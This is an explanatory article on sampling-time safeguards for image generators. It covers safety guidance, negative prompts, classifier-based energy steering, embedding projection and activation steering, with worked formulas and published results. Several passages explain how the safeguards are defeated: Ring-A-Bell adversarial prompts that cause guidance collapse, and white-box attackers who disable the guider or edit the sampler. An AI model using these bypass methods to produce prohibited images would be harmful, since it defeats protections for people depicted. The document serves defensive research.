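# Steering image generators at sampling time: a safeguard for hosted services, not for released weights

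## What is sampling-time steering, and who controls the sampling?

Sampling-time steering is a family of safeguards for text-to-image models, which turn a written description into a picture. These models build a picture in anywhere from one step to several dozen. A steering method intervenes during generation to keep out unwanted content, such as nudity, a real person's face or a living artist's style. Safety guidance changes the formula that makes the picture follow the prompt, adding a term that moves the picture away from a named concept. Embedding projection removes part of the prompt's numerical form before the image network receives it. Activation steering changes the vectors inside that network while it runs.

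Each of these methods adds code to the program that runs the trained model and leaves the model itself unchanged. It takes effect only when whoever runs the program includes that code.

### The parts of a text-to-image model

Most of the image generators in this field are diffusion models or close relatives. To train one, a developer takes captioned images, adds varying amounts of random noise, and trains a neural network to predict that noise from the noisy image. A program can then generate a new image by starting from pure noise and repeatedly removing a little of the noise the network predicts.

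Much of the research on removing concepts from image generators used early versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly released model. Its design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). A developer can completely separate the three parts of the model that matter here.

The text encoder turns the prompt into a text embedding, a list of vectors, one for each word or word fragment. Stable Diffusion does this with CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.

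The denoiser, the network that predicts the noise, takes in the unfinished image, a number for the current step and the text embedding. The text influences the image through cross-attention. Each location in the image produces a query, each text vector supplies a key and a value, and the location draws most on the values whose keys best match its query. The denoiser has about 860 million parameters, compared with 123 million in the text encoder, according to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

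The sampler is the code that calls the denoiser step by step. It contains no trained weights. Hugging Face's *Understanding pipelines, models and schedulers*, a tutorial for its widely used Diffusers library, shows how to load the text encoder and the denoiser from separate folders, then swap one scheduler (the part of the sampler that computes each step) for another with a single line of code.

Stable Diffusion also has an image decoder. To save computation, the denoiser works on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent. The latent for a 512 by 512 pixel picture measures 64 by 64. The decoder expands the finished latent into pixels in one pass.

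Newer models have a different denoiser but still divide the work among the same kinds of components. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the FLUX models replace the older U-Net with a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, and predict the direction from noise to image, called a velocity, instead of the noise itself. Hugging Face's *Quickstart* lists a text encoder, a scheduler, a U-Net or transformer, and an image decoder as the components of a standard text-to-image model.

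### One denoising step

The sampler starts with a latent of pure random noise. At each step it passes the current latent, the step number and the text embedding to the denoiser, which predicts the noise. The scheduler uses that prediction to compute a slightly cleaner latent, which becomes the input to the next step. In the Hugging Face tutorial, the loop takes fewer than a dozen lines of code and runs 25 times. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, used 28 steps for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 50 for FLUX Dev, and 4 for distilled models, which developers train to imitate a slower model in fewer steps.

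The content of a picture settles early in this process. At any step, the sampler can estimate the finished picture by removing all the remaining noise at once. Tan, Cai and Asif (2026), in *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models*, examined these estimates for prompts about particular people and could identify the person by step 10 of 50. The remaining steps mostly add detail. A safeguard that works during sampling can therefore act on the content long before the picture is finished.

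In practice the sampler rarely uses the denoiser's prediction as it stands. It uses classifier-free guidance, a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced and that OpenAI's DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series all adopted, as *Generative Models* (2026) recounts. During training the developer randomly discards some of the captions, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. During sampling the program obtains both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

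guided prediction = ε(z, ∅) + s × [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)]

Here ε is the denoiser, z the current latent, c the text embedding of the prompt, ∅ the embedding of an empty prompt, and s the guidance scale. The denoiser also takes the step number as an input, which the formula omits. The bracketed term is the change the prompt makes to the prediction. With s = 0 the prompt has no effect, and with s = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Values above 1 move the result past that prediction, further from the unprompted one.

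Suppose the denoiser predicts 0.2 for one number in the latent without the prompt and 0.3 with it. At a scale of 7.5, the default in Hugging Face's library, the sampler uses 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. Raising the scale makes images follow the prompt more closely but reduces their variety, and very high values can spoil them.

Published scales follow two conventions, so they need care when compared. Ho and Salimans wrote the formula with a weight w equal to s − 1, so a setting of 7.5 in their original form has the same effect as 8.5 in the form above. Hugging Face's *Guiders*, the current documentation for this part of the library, gives both forms.

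Standard guidance runs the denoiser twice per step, once with the prompt and once without. *CFG-Parallel*, a documentation page for the model-serving program vLLM, notes that the second run typically takes either an empty prompt or a negative prompt, which describes what the user does not want. When a negative prompt replaces ∅, the formula pushes the picture away from that description. Safety guidance develops this crude form of steering by giving the unwanted concept its own term.

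### A change to the weights and a change to the code

The weights are the trained numbers in the networks, and a checkpoint is a file of them. The guidance formula is not in that file. Ziv and Sharif describe guidance in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large as "external to the model weights", and in the Hugging Face tutorial it occupies one line between the call to the denoiser and the call to the scheduler. The library's newer version puts guidance in a component of its own, a guider. A programmer can replace the guider, limit it to a fraction of the steps or set its "enabled" option to false. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* adds that the guider does not appear in the index file that lists a model's components: the software creates a default one when the pipeline starts. (Some models are exceptions. FLUX Dev takes the scale as an input and imitates guided generation in one run of the denoiser,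 because its developer trained that behaviour into the weights.)

A developer who changes a model's weights produces a new checkpoint, and anyone who loads it gets the altered network, whichever sampler they use. Changes to the sampling code leave the checkpoint as it was, so they have no effect on another program that loads the same file. This is true even of activation steering, which modifies the internal vectors the denoiser computes for one picture but not the stored weights.

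Low-rank adapters (LoRAs) fall between weights and code. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that a developer trains while the original weights stay frozen. The developer can merge the adapter into the checkpoint, which makes it part of the distributed model. If the developer distributes it separately, whoever assembles the pipeline decides whether to load it, just as they decide which code to run.

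### The other safeguards

A developer can also remove unwanted images before training, which gives the model less opportunity to learn a concept. Weight erasure changes the weights after training so that the model stops producing the concept. Both methods leave their effect in the checkpoint. A prompt filter inspects or rewrites the request before generation, and an image filter inspects the finished picture and can block it. These filters, like steering, are part of the software around the model. An older page of Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* describes an image filter, called "safety_checker", that the library supplied for Stable Diffusion.

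Tan and colleagues group the safeguards for a trained model into filters, changes to the weights, and steering, and criticise all three. Filters block too many harmless requests and let through prompts that an attacker has optimised against them. Changing the weights requires carefully chosen examples of what to forget and keep, and often lowers the quality of other pictures. Steering keeps quality higher and needs no training, but existing methods either work only on the prompt's embedding, with weaker results, or depend on curated sets of images. Tan and colleagues were arguing for their own steering method, so their ranking deserves some caution, though the drawbacks they name are familiar.

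Their method steers after the guidance formula and the scheduler have run for a step. A separate vision model then examines the estimate of the finished picture. If it puts the probability of a forbidden concept above one half, the sampler adjusts the latent before continuing. The forbidden concepts are a list of words, which an operator can extend without retraining anything.

Terminology in this literature is not settled. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) uses "concept erasure" for methods ranging from retraining the denoiser to rewriting a prompt with a language model. It separates methods that modify the weights from those that intervene during generation, which is the distinction that matters for control.

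### Who holds the weights and who runs the code

In a hosted service, a company runs a text-to-image model on its own machines and users only send requests. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes a checkpoint that anyone can download and run, so the same checkpoint can be used in different setups.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who runs the sampling code |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | The developer |
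| Another company hosts the model | The developer and the host; everyone, if the release is open | The host |
| Closed app on the user's device | The app maker, with a copy inside the app on the device | The app maker's program, on the user's hardware |
| Local pipeline | The user | The user |

FLUX's developer keeps the weights of FLUX Pro closed but offers those of FLUX Dev, a model distilled from it, for download. FLUX Pro users therefore depend on a service for every picture, while FLUX Dev users can either use a service or write their own sampling loop.

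In the second row, two companies divide responsibility. A developer may design and test a steering method, but the host decides whether to install it, how strong to make it and which settings to expose to customers. The third row is the least stable because the weights are on the user's device. The app's user can ordinarily only type a prompt, but someone who extracts the weights has moved to the fourth row. How difficult that is depends on how the app maker protected the file.

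### Two kinds of adversary

Researchers who test these safeguards assume an adversary who wants a picture the safeguard should prevent. Their results mean little unless the reader knows what that adversary can do.

The first kind of adversary can only send prompts. Ziv and Sharif take this as their main case, as much earlier work did. This adversary sees the returned pictures and can try as often as the service permits, so Ziv and Sharif also report a measure that counts a prompt as a failure if a detector flags any of five pictures made from different random noise. Such an adversary can also use attacks, described by Kim and Qi, that search for effective wording with a text encoder on the attacker's own computer, without using the target's denoiser. This is practical because many services use text encoders that are the same as, or similar to, publicly available ones.

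The second kind has the weights. In *Responsible Diffusion*, Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025) define "white-box" attackers as those with unrestricted access to a model's parameters, architecture and source code, and consider such access common in the open-source community. Kim and Qi call access to the denoiser rare in the real world. The two judgements apply to different rows of the table, since access to the denoiser is unusual against a closed service but automatic with an open-weight release. Wei and colleagues also describe an intermediate "gray-box" attacker, who can extract the denoiser's output at each step without seeing its parameters.

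Tests against white-box attackers can understate what someone with the weights can do. In several of the attacks that Kim and Qi survey, the attacker uses the denoiser to find a better prompt, then submits that prompt to the protected model in the usual way. Someone running the model locally can also choose the sampler, edit any line of it, and train the weights further. From here on, "the second adversary" means an attacker with all of these options.

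How well does sampling-time steering protect against each of these adversaries, and how much of that protection remains once a developer releases the weights? If little remains, would writing the same change into the weights protect a released model any better?

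## How does safety guidance push an image away from a concept?

In classifier-free guidance, the denoiser predicts the noise with the prompt and without it. Safety guidance adds a third prediction, based on a written description of what the picture should not contain, and the sampler subtracts some of what that description contributes. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for Stable Diffusion. Its description was a single list of 20 terms, including "hate", "nudity", "blood", "drug use" and "weapons", which drew on the content policies of services such as DALL-E.

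The wording of a prompt was a poor predictor of what the picture would show. Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 user-written Stable Diffusion prompts that seemed likely to produce disturbing pictures. An automatic scorer rated only 1.5% of the prompts as toxic, yet image classifiers flagged 39% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from them. (The classifiers were cautious, with a false alarm rate of roughly 9%.) A filter that looks for offensive words would let nearly all of these prompts through. Safety guidance uses the denoiser's predictions instead, so it can respond when nudity starts to form in a picture, even if the prompt never mentioned it.

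The method needs no separate classifier or further training, because it uses what the denoiser learned about the concept from its training images. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advised against removing every objectionable image from the training data, since a denoiser that had learned nothing about a concept would give the sampler no direction to move away from.

### The safety term

The calculation takes place separately at every number in the latent. For one such position, let n be the prediction with no prompt, p the prediction with the user's prompt, and u the prediction with the unsafe concept. Ordinary guidance with scale s gives

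n + s × (p − n)

Safety guidance subtracts a further term, g, inside the brackets:

n + s × (p − n − g), where g = m × (u − n)

The difference u − n is the change that the unsafe description makes to the prediction, just as p − n is the change that the prompt makes. Adding g instead of subtracting it would push the picture towards the concept. The factor m lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the change to subtract:

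m = min(1, S × |p − u|) if p − u is below λ; otherwise m = 0

Here S is the safety scale and λ is the threshold. The test against λ is meant to select only the positions where the prompt is moving the image towards the unsafe concept.

The published equation has max(1, |φ|), where φ is S × (p − u), but the formula above uses a minimum. The maximum appears to be a slip, although the pseudo-code in the appendix repeats it. Schramowski and colleagues write that they clip the factor to avoid spoiling the image, and that a larger safety scale only sets more values to 1. A minimum has that effect, whereas a maximum would keep the factor at 1 or above and let it grow into the hundreds.

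Suppose s is 7.5, S is 1000 and λ is 0.01, the defaults listed in *Safe Stable Diffusion*, Hugging Face's documentation for a pipeline that implements the method. (Hugging Face still includes the pipeline in its library but no longer maintains it.) For simplicity, let the prediction without a prompt be 0.

At one position the prompt gives 0.10 and the unsafe concept gives 0.30. Ordinary guidance would produce 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.75. The difference p − u is −0.20, below the threshold, so the safety term applies. Multiplying 0.20 by 1000 gives 200, which the formula caps at 1, so g is 1 × 0.30 = 0.30. The result is 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.30) = −1.5, so the sampler moves this number in the opposite direction from ordinary guidance.

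At another position the prompt gives 0.20 and the concept 0.05. The difference is 0.15, above the threshold, so g is 0 and the result stays at 7.5 × 0.20 = 1.5.

If the factor had really been a maximum, the first position would have been 7.5 × (0.10 − 200 × 0.30), or about −449, far outside the range of values the denoiser handles.

The cap makes m behave almost like a switch. With a safety scale of 1000, any difference larger than 0.001 sets m to 1, so raising the scale further changes little. The threshold matters more because it determines how many positions the safety term affects. Schramowski and colleagues call it the most important parameter and recommend values from 0 to 0.03.

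The test also treats positive and negative values differently, because it compares signed values. Reversing both signs at the first position gives −0.10 for the prompt and −0.30 for the concept. The concept's value still has the same sign as the prompt's and is three times as large, but p − u is now +0.20, so the safety term does not apply and the result stays at −0.75. At a low threshold, the method therefore corrects only some of the positions where the prompt and concept values have the same sign. A higher threshold corrects more of them but also changes positions that have little to do with the concept.

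A safety scale of 0 restores ordinary guidance exactly. The factor becomes min(1, 0) = 0 at every position, so g disappears and n + s × (p − n) remains. The paper's code repository, ml-research's *Safe Latent Diffusion*, gives this setting for reproducing the original Stable Diffusion's image. In Hugging Face's pipeline, any safety scale below 1 disables the safety term.

### Warm-up and momentum

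Schramowski and colleagues added two adjustments to remove the unwanted content while changing the rest of the picture as little as possible.

The warm-up leaves the safety term out of the first few steps, so the overall composition forms as it would without it. Schramowski and colleagues recommend a warm-up of between 5 and 20 steps, and never more than half the total. Hugging Face's default is 10 steps out of 50. By then the subject of a picture has often appeared, so the safety term has to revise content that has largely settled. In the examples they plotted step by step, figures gained clothes at an earlier step when the settings were stronger.

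Momentum makes up for some of the delay. The sampler keeps a running average of the safety term at each position, v, and adds a share of it to the next one:

g = m × (u − n) + a × v

new v = b × v + (1 − b) × g

The running average starts at 0. The defaults are a = 0.3 and b = 0.4. The average builds up during the warm-up, before the sampler applies the safety term, so positions that have pointed towards the concept from the start get a stronger push once the warm-up ends.

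In the worked example, suppose the predictions at the first position stay at 0.10 and 0.30 throughout the warm-up. The safety term starts at 0.30, rises to 0.354 at the next step and levels off near 0.43. When the sampler starts applying it, the result is about −2.5 instead of −1.5. With a safety scale of 0, the average stays at 0, so the sampler still uses ordinary guidance. Schramowski and colleagues warn that values of a above 0.5 are likely to cause visible flaws in the image.

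An operator can change the list of unwanted terms, the safety scale, the threshold, the warm-up and the momentum between pictures. Schramowski and colleagues defined four presets for these settings, from Weak to Max.

### Negative prompts

Negative prompting is older and simpler. It puts the unsafe description where the empty prompt would normally go:

u + s × (p − u)

This needs only two runs of the denoiser, the same as ordinary guidance, while safety guidance needs three. It has no threshold, so it alters every position. The table applies both methods to the positions from the worked example. The second-to-last column uses the Max preset's threshold of 1.0 and leaves out momentum.

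| Prompt prediction | Concept prediction | Ordinary guidance | Safety guidance, λ = 0.01 | Safety guidance, λ = 1.0 | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.75 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 1.175 |
| −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

At the high threshold, safety guidance and the negative prompt give similar numbers. Schramowski and colleagues also found that Max often behaved like a negative prompt in finished pictures. The two methods are similar because, where the factor m equals 1, the safety formula simplifies to n + s × (p − u), which differs from the negative prompt's formula only in starting from n instead of u.

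People use negative prompts for ordinary purposes, such as avoiding blurred pictures. Schramowski and colleagues point out that users would lose this tool if a service filled the negative prompt with its own list. Safety guidance leaves the negative prompt free for users. The code in MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a version of the pipeline for another software framework, sends the denoiser three embeddings together: the user's negative prompt (or an empty one), the prompt, and the safety concept.

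The larger problem is prompts that lead to a concept without naming it. In *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression*, Jain, Shibuya and colleagues (2024) traced this problem to the formula's starting point, u, which is the prediction for the forbidden concept. A negative prompt pushes the image away from that concept by a multiple of p − u. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes the denoiser respond much as it does to the forbidden description, p approaches u and the push shrinks. When the two are equal, only u remains, and the sampler follows the prediction for the concept it was supposed to avoid. Jain and colleagues call this guidance collapse.

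This calculation does not use the words of the prompt. A prompt that copied the negative prompt exactly would also cause a collapse, but a word filter can stop it. The filter is much less likely to stop prompts from Ring-A-Bell, an attack that uses an evolutionary search to find text that brings back a removed concept. Many of these prompts look like random fragments of words.

To test whether such prompts bring the two predictions together, Jain and colleagues measured the distance between them at each step, for Ring-A-Bell prompts aimed at nudity and for harmless prompts. The distance fell below 1.0 in 39% of cases for the attack prompts and 10% for the harmless ones, and on average it stayed smaller for the attack prompts throughout the process. This supports their explanation, though in most cases the distance shrank without reaching zero, which weakens the push but doesn't remove it.

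Their remedy, called TraSCE, has two parts. They start from the prediction without a prompt, using n + s × (p − u), so that a collapse leaves n, which has no connection to the concept. Safety guidance already computes this expression wherever its factor is 1. (It has a small blind spot of its own, since the factor falls to 0 as p − u does, and at exact equality the formula returns ordinary guidance towards the concept. With a safety scale of 1000, this weakening affects only positions where the predictions differ by less than 0.001.)

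Starting from n is not always enough, because a prompt whose predictions differ somewhat from those for the concept can still steer the picture through the remaining difference. The other part of the remedy is to adjust the latent to bring p and u even closer together, deliberately causing a collapse, which now leads to a neutral result. This adjustment would damage harmless pictures if it were applied to every prompt, so Jain and colleagues weight it by exp(−δ²/2σ²), where δ is the distance between p and u, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. With σ = 1, their setting for nudity, the weight is 0.88 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.61 at a distance of 1, but only 0.01 at a distance of 3.

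Pushing an image away from a concept may also stop it from matching the prompt. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that garbled attack prompts can produce less coherent pictures under their method than under others. Their method also affects harmless requests. When they suppressed one of ten object categories on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a classifier almost never recognised the forbidden object, but its accuracy on the other categories fell from 78.2% to 55.8%.

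Published comparisons disagree about whether a negative prompt or safety guidance works better. On their own prompts, Schramowski and colleagues found that 18% of pictures were inappropriate with a negative prompt, 13% with safety guidance's Strong preset and 9% with its Max preset. Jain and colleagues, testing the same model, found that a negative prompt stopped more attempts to obtain nudity than Max did on all seven sets of prompts they used. For violence, Max worked better, with attacks succeeding 40% of the time, compared with 95% against the negative prompt. The wording of the negative prompts may explain part of the disagreement. Jain and colleagues used eight terms specifically about nudity but only "violence, blood" for violence, while Schramowski and colleagues used one general list of 20 terms for everything. Each ranking therefore applies only to the negative prompts tested.

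### Guidance by an outside judge

All of these methods use the denoiser's response to a piece of text to represent the unwanted concept. The sampler can also use a separate model to evaluate the image as it forms. In the energy steering of Tan and colleagues, that model is either CLIP or a vision-language model, which can answer questions about an image.

By Bayes' rule, the direction that makes an image more probable for a given prompt is the sum of two directions. One makes the image more probable in general, and the other makes the prompt a better description of it. Classifier-free guidance approximates the second direction without a classifier. Tan and colleagues add a classifier back for safety and subtract the direction that makes the forbidden concept a better description of the image.

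This amounts to dividing each image's probability by the judge's probability that it shows the concept, raised to the power of the steering strength. With a strength of 1, the probability of an image that the judge rates 90% likely to show the concept falls by a factor of 90 relative to that of an image rated 1% likely. The "energy" in the name is a penalty, as in physics, where states with higher energy are less probable.

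At each step, the judge scores a decoded estimate of the finished picture. The sampler intervenes only when the concept's probability exceeds 0.5. It then adds some fresh noise, calculates how each number in the latent would have to change to lower the judge's score, and moves the latent in that direction. The move is larger when the probability is higher.

When the method uses CLIP to judge images, the operator writes one list of forbidden concepts and another of harmless ones. CLIP scores how well the image matches each entry, and the method combines the scores in each list so that the best match dominates. It then subtracts the harmless total from the forbidden total. A positive result means the probability that the image contains a forbidden concept is above 0.5.

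The combined score is the logarithm of an average of exponentials, so adding concepts to the forbidden list can weaken the entries already on it. Suppose the picture scores 10 on a forbidden concept and 9 on the harmless list. With that concept alone on the forbidden list, the difference is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the sampler intervenes. If the operator adds three concepts that score only 2 each, the combined forbidden score drops to about 8.6, the probability falls to 0.40 and the sampler does nothing for the same picture. Tan and colleagues chose this formula so that lists of different lengths would be comparable, but an operator who keeps extending the list would need to check that the old entries still work.

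A vision-language model does not need a list of harmless concepts. The sampler gives the model the picture and a question, "Does this picture contain the forbidden concept?", then compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the ratio is 3 to 1, so the model's estimated probability that the picture contains the concept is 0.75.

The judge has to work from early, blurry estimates for the correction to come in time. Tan and colleagues tested whether it can do this for nudity by averaging scores over 100 prompts. For both kinds of judge, the average scores separated safe from unsafe prompts early in the process. The averages don't show how often a single image's score falls on the wrong side of 0.5, the threshold for intervening.

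Scoring the picture with a separate neural network, such as CLIP, avoids guidance collapse because it doesn't compare two of the denoiser's predictions. It also works with more models. Safe Latent Diffusion needs the prediction without a prompt, so it applies only to models that use classifier-free guidance. The energy method needs only a latent and the denoiser's output, whether that output is noise or a velocity. However, the sampler must decode a picture and run the scoring network at every step, and must backpropagate the score through both the decoder and the network whenever it intervenes. The protection also depends on the scoring network, so if CLIP fails to recognise a forbidden person's face, the sampler makes no correction at any step.

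## How do embedding projection and activation steering remove a concept?

Embedding projection and activation steering both assume that a concept such as nudity corresponds to a direction in the space of the vectors they change. Subtracting a vector's component along that direction should then weaken the concept and leave the rest of the vector's content in place.

### The projection formula

Let e be one vector of the text embedding and u the concept's direction, scaled to length 1. Embedding projection replaces e with

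e′ = e − β(e·u)u

The dot product e·u measures how far e extends along u, and the steering strength β sets how much of that to remove.

Suppose the concept direction is u = (0.6, 0.8) and the embedding is e = (1, 2). Then e·u = 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, so the part of e along u is 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76). Subtracting all of it (β = 1) leaves (−0.32, 0.24), whose dot product with u is zero. Subtracting half of it (β = 0.5) leaves (0.34, 1.12), whose dot product with u is 1.1, half the original.

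An operator can get the direction u from a phrase such as "Pornography" by encoding it with the model's own text encoder and dividing the resulting vector by its length. Operators usually want to list several phrases, and phrases about one subject overlap, so removing their directions one after another can bring back part of a direction already removed. Suppose two phrases have the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and e is (1, 2, 2). Removing the first direction leaves (0, 2, 2). Removing the second then gives (−0.96, 0.72, 2), which again has a component along the first.

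The standard solution is to remove everything that lies in the space the phrases span. With the phrase vectors as the columns of a matrix C, the matrix

P = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

extracts that part of any vector, and Pe takes the place of (e·u)u in the formula. In the example, e′ becomes (0, 0, 2), with nothing left along either phrase. Each phrase that adds a new direction enlarges the space, so a longer list also removes more from harmless prompts.

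### SAFREE: choosing the tokens and the steps

Applying the projection to every word of every prompt would distort many ordinary requests. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) limits it to certain tokens (words or word fragments) and certain denoising steps.

To find the tokens, SAFREE leaves out one token at a time, averages the vectors of the others, and measures how far this average is from the space of unwanted phrases. If the distance grows when a token is missing, that token brought the prompt closer to the concept. SAFREE selects a token when its distance is more than 1% above the mean distance for the other tokens. For a four-token prompt with distances of 5.00, 5.02, 4.98 and 5.20, it selects only the last, because 5.20 exceeds 1.01 × 5.00 = 5.05.

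This test compares tokens only with one another. If every token in a prompt contributed equally to the concept, the distances would be equal and SAFREE would select none. SAFREE can also select a token in a harmless prompt simply because that token lies a little closer to the concept than the rest.

SAFREE then projects each selected token's vector out of the concept space. It projects the result into the space spanned by the averages from the token test, which keeps it close to what the rest of the prompt contains. This second projection can bring back a little of the concept, because the two spaces are generally not at right angles. Traces of the concept may also remain in tokens that SAFREE did not select, since CLIP's text encoder builds each token's vector partly from the words before it.

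Yoon and colleagues also tried replacing the selected tokens with empty ones. Pictures from ordinary captions then drifted slightly further from the original model's, with an FID of 37.6 compared with 36.5 for projection. (FID measures the statistical distance between two sets of images, and lower values mean that the sets are more alike.)

The next rule decides how long to use the filtered embedding. SAFREE computes the cosine similarity between the original embedding and its projected version, which is 1 when they point the same way, and uses the filtered version for

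10 × sigmoid(1 − similarity)

steps, rounded to a whole number. After that the denoiser receives the original embedding again. The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A similarity of 1 gives 5 steps, a similarity of 0 gives 7, and the lowest possible value, −1, gives 9. As published, then, the rule always filters between 5 and 9 steps, even for a harmless prompt and however many steps the sampler takes. If those are the opening steps, they cover much of the period in which the content settles in a 50-step run, but a smaller part of it in a 100-step run.

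Yoon and colleagues call the last component "re-attention", although it doesn't change the attention weights. It compares the denoiser's internal image features under the original and the filtered embedding, and uses a Fourier transform to separate broad patterns, such as layout and colour, from fine detail. Where the filtered embedding has made a broad pattern stronger, SAFREE multiplies it by a number below 1. (The published equation has this condition, while the accompanying text describes the opposite one. The equation fits the stated aim, which is to damp patterns that the filtered embedding accentuates.)

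The comparison needs features for both embeddings, which adds work for the denoiser. In a test with 100 steps, SAFREE took 9.85 seconds per image and safety guidance took 9.82, while two models with edited weights took about 6.8. The difference of about 3 seconds is close to what a third run of the denoiser at every step would add.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAFREE lowered the attack success rate on all five prompt sets. It also kept ordinary pictures closer to the originals than safety guidance's Max preset did, with an FID of 36.35 compared with 50.51 (lower is closer). To test the removal of artistic styles, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o choose the artist from five candidates, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. GPT-4o picked Van Gogh for 95% of the original model's Van Gogh pictures and for 35% after SAFREE was used to remove the style. Accuracy for the other artists fell from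 95% to 85%. SAFREE also reduced the share of unsafe clips from CogVideoX-5B, an open video model, from 76% to 30% for sexual prompts but only from 80% to 59% for violent ones.

### Adjusting the embedding from the picture

SAFREE computes its filtered embedding from the prompt alone, before any image exists. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Safe Text Embedding Guidance, which uses the image as it forms. Like the energy steering of Tan and colleagues, this method relies on an external evaluator, but it corrects the text embedding instead of the latent.

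At a given step, the sampler runs the denoiser with the current embedding c and estimates the finished picture. A safety function g scores the estimate, with higher scores for safer pictures. The sampler calculates how each number in c would have to change to raise the score, and updates the embedding:

c ← c + ρ∇g

Here ∇g is the gradient of the score with respect to c, and ρ is the steering strength. The denoiser then runs again with the new embedding. Because the score depends on the random noise as well as the prompt, two pictures from the same prompt can receive different corrections.

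The operator chooses g. For nudity, Na and colleagues used the negative sum of the confidence scores from NudeNet, an open-source detector that draws boxes around exposed body parts. For violence, they used the negative of CLIP's score for how well the picture matched a violent description. For an artist's style, g was the picture's score for the word "art" minus its score for the artist's name. To save time, the sampler can check only some of the steps and update the embedding only when the score passes a threshold.

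Na and colleagues moved the embedding because no detector's score is an accurate probability. A detector may rank pictures correctly from safe to unsafe and still exaggerate the differences between them. In the paper's example, the prompt calls for points on a plane around (1, 0), the safe region centres on (1, 2), and the correct compromise centres on (1, 1). Moving the points directly gave the right distribution when the safety score was proportional to the true probability, but a biased one when the score kept the same ranking and fell off much more steeply. In the second case, moving the condition (the counterpart of the text embedding) was more accurate. In an image model, the denoiser still responds to a text embedding, so the correction favours pictures that are likely under the model for a nearby embedding.

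The method worked on several newer models. On violent prompts from Ring-A-Bell, the share of pictures that GPT-4o judged safe rose from 11% to 70% on FLUX and from 4% to 77% on SDXL, at the strongest of three settings. It rose from 2% to 80% on LCM, a distilled model, but LCM's pictures changed more than the other models' did.

The nudity results need more careful interpretation because NudeNet both guided the sampler and scored the pictures. By its scores, the share of safe pictures rose from 8% to between 79% and 92%, but some of that gain may be specific to NudeNet. Na and colleagues also report scores from a separate image classifier as a check. On ordinary captions, image quality held up, with an FID of 22.00 compared with 23.22 for the unmodified model, but pictures matched their captions slightly less well.

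The main computational demand is memory, because the gradient has to pass back through the detector, the image decoder and the denoiser. Energy steering avoids the pass through the denoiser. A batch of four pictures needed 45.4 GB of graphics memory, compared with 8.23 GB without the method, and took 24 to 51 seconds instead of 16. Halving the precision of the calculations cut the memory to 22.8 GB with almost no change in safety.

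### Steering vectors

Activation steering uses a concept direction inside the denoiser. A phrase's vector represents a concept only roughly, because it also encodes whatever the phrase has in common with other text. A difference of means removes that common part. The developer runs the model on prompts with and without the concept, averages the internal vectors for each group, and subtracts one average from the other.

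*CASteer* (Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues, 2025) steers the outputs of the cross-attention layers, where information from the prompt enters the image. The model generates pictures from pairs of prompts with and without the concept, such as "A picture of a man, baroque style" and "A picture of a man". At each step, the developer records what every cross-attention layer adds at every patch of the image. The developer then averages these outputs over the patches and prompts, subtracts the average without the concept from the average with it, and scales the difference to length 1. This gives one steering vector for each layer and step, or 800 vectors for 16 layers and 50 steps. Gaintseva and colleagues used 50 pairs of prompts for concrete subjects such as the cartoon dog Snoopy and 210 for abstract ones such as nudity.

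During generation, CASteer applies the projection formula with the steering vector as u and a patch's cross-attention output as e. The dot product measures how much of the concept each patch contains. In an SDXL example, the dot product was high at the patches that became Snoopy, even at the first denoising step, and low everywhere in pictures of Pikachu or an ordinary dog.

Gaintseva and colleagues set β to 2, so the formula subtracts twice the concept's component, reversing its sign. In the worked example, e = (1, 2) becomes (−1.64, −1.52), and its dot product with u changes from 2.2 to −2.2. This reflection preserves the vector's length, √5, so later layers receive vectors of a normal size. Setting β to 1 would shrink the length to 0.4.

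A reflection also reverses patches that pointed away from the concept. Take e = (−1, 0.5), whose dot product with u is −0.2. With β = 2 it becomes (−0.76, 0.82), with a dot product of +0.2, so the formula has added some of the concept. To prevent this, Gaintseva and colleagues leave a patch alone when its dot product is negative, a step they call clipping. (Without clipping, the operation is a fixed matrix, so a developer could fold it into the weights.)

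They tested the method on the prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected. NudeNet detected 646 nude body parts in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The method reduced this to 12 without clipping and 7 with clipping, while safety guidance at its Medium preset reduced it to 212. On ordinary captions, the FID improved slightly, from 14.04 to 13.02.

Removing seven kinds of content together was much less successful. Gaintseva and colleagues averaged the vectors for hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, and sexual, shocking and illegal content into one. The share of inappropriate pictures fell from 48.9% to 25.6%. Safety guidance left a higher share overall, 33.7%, but the averaged vector did not beat it for hate or harassment. Averaging probably weakened the removal, since the combined vector points only partly along each concept. Another option is to make the vectors perpendicular to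 one another and apply them in turn, which avoids the overlap problem of the projection example.

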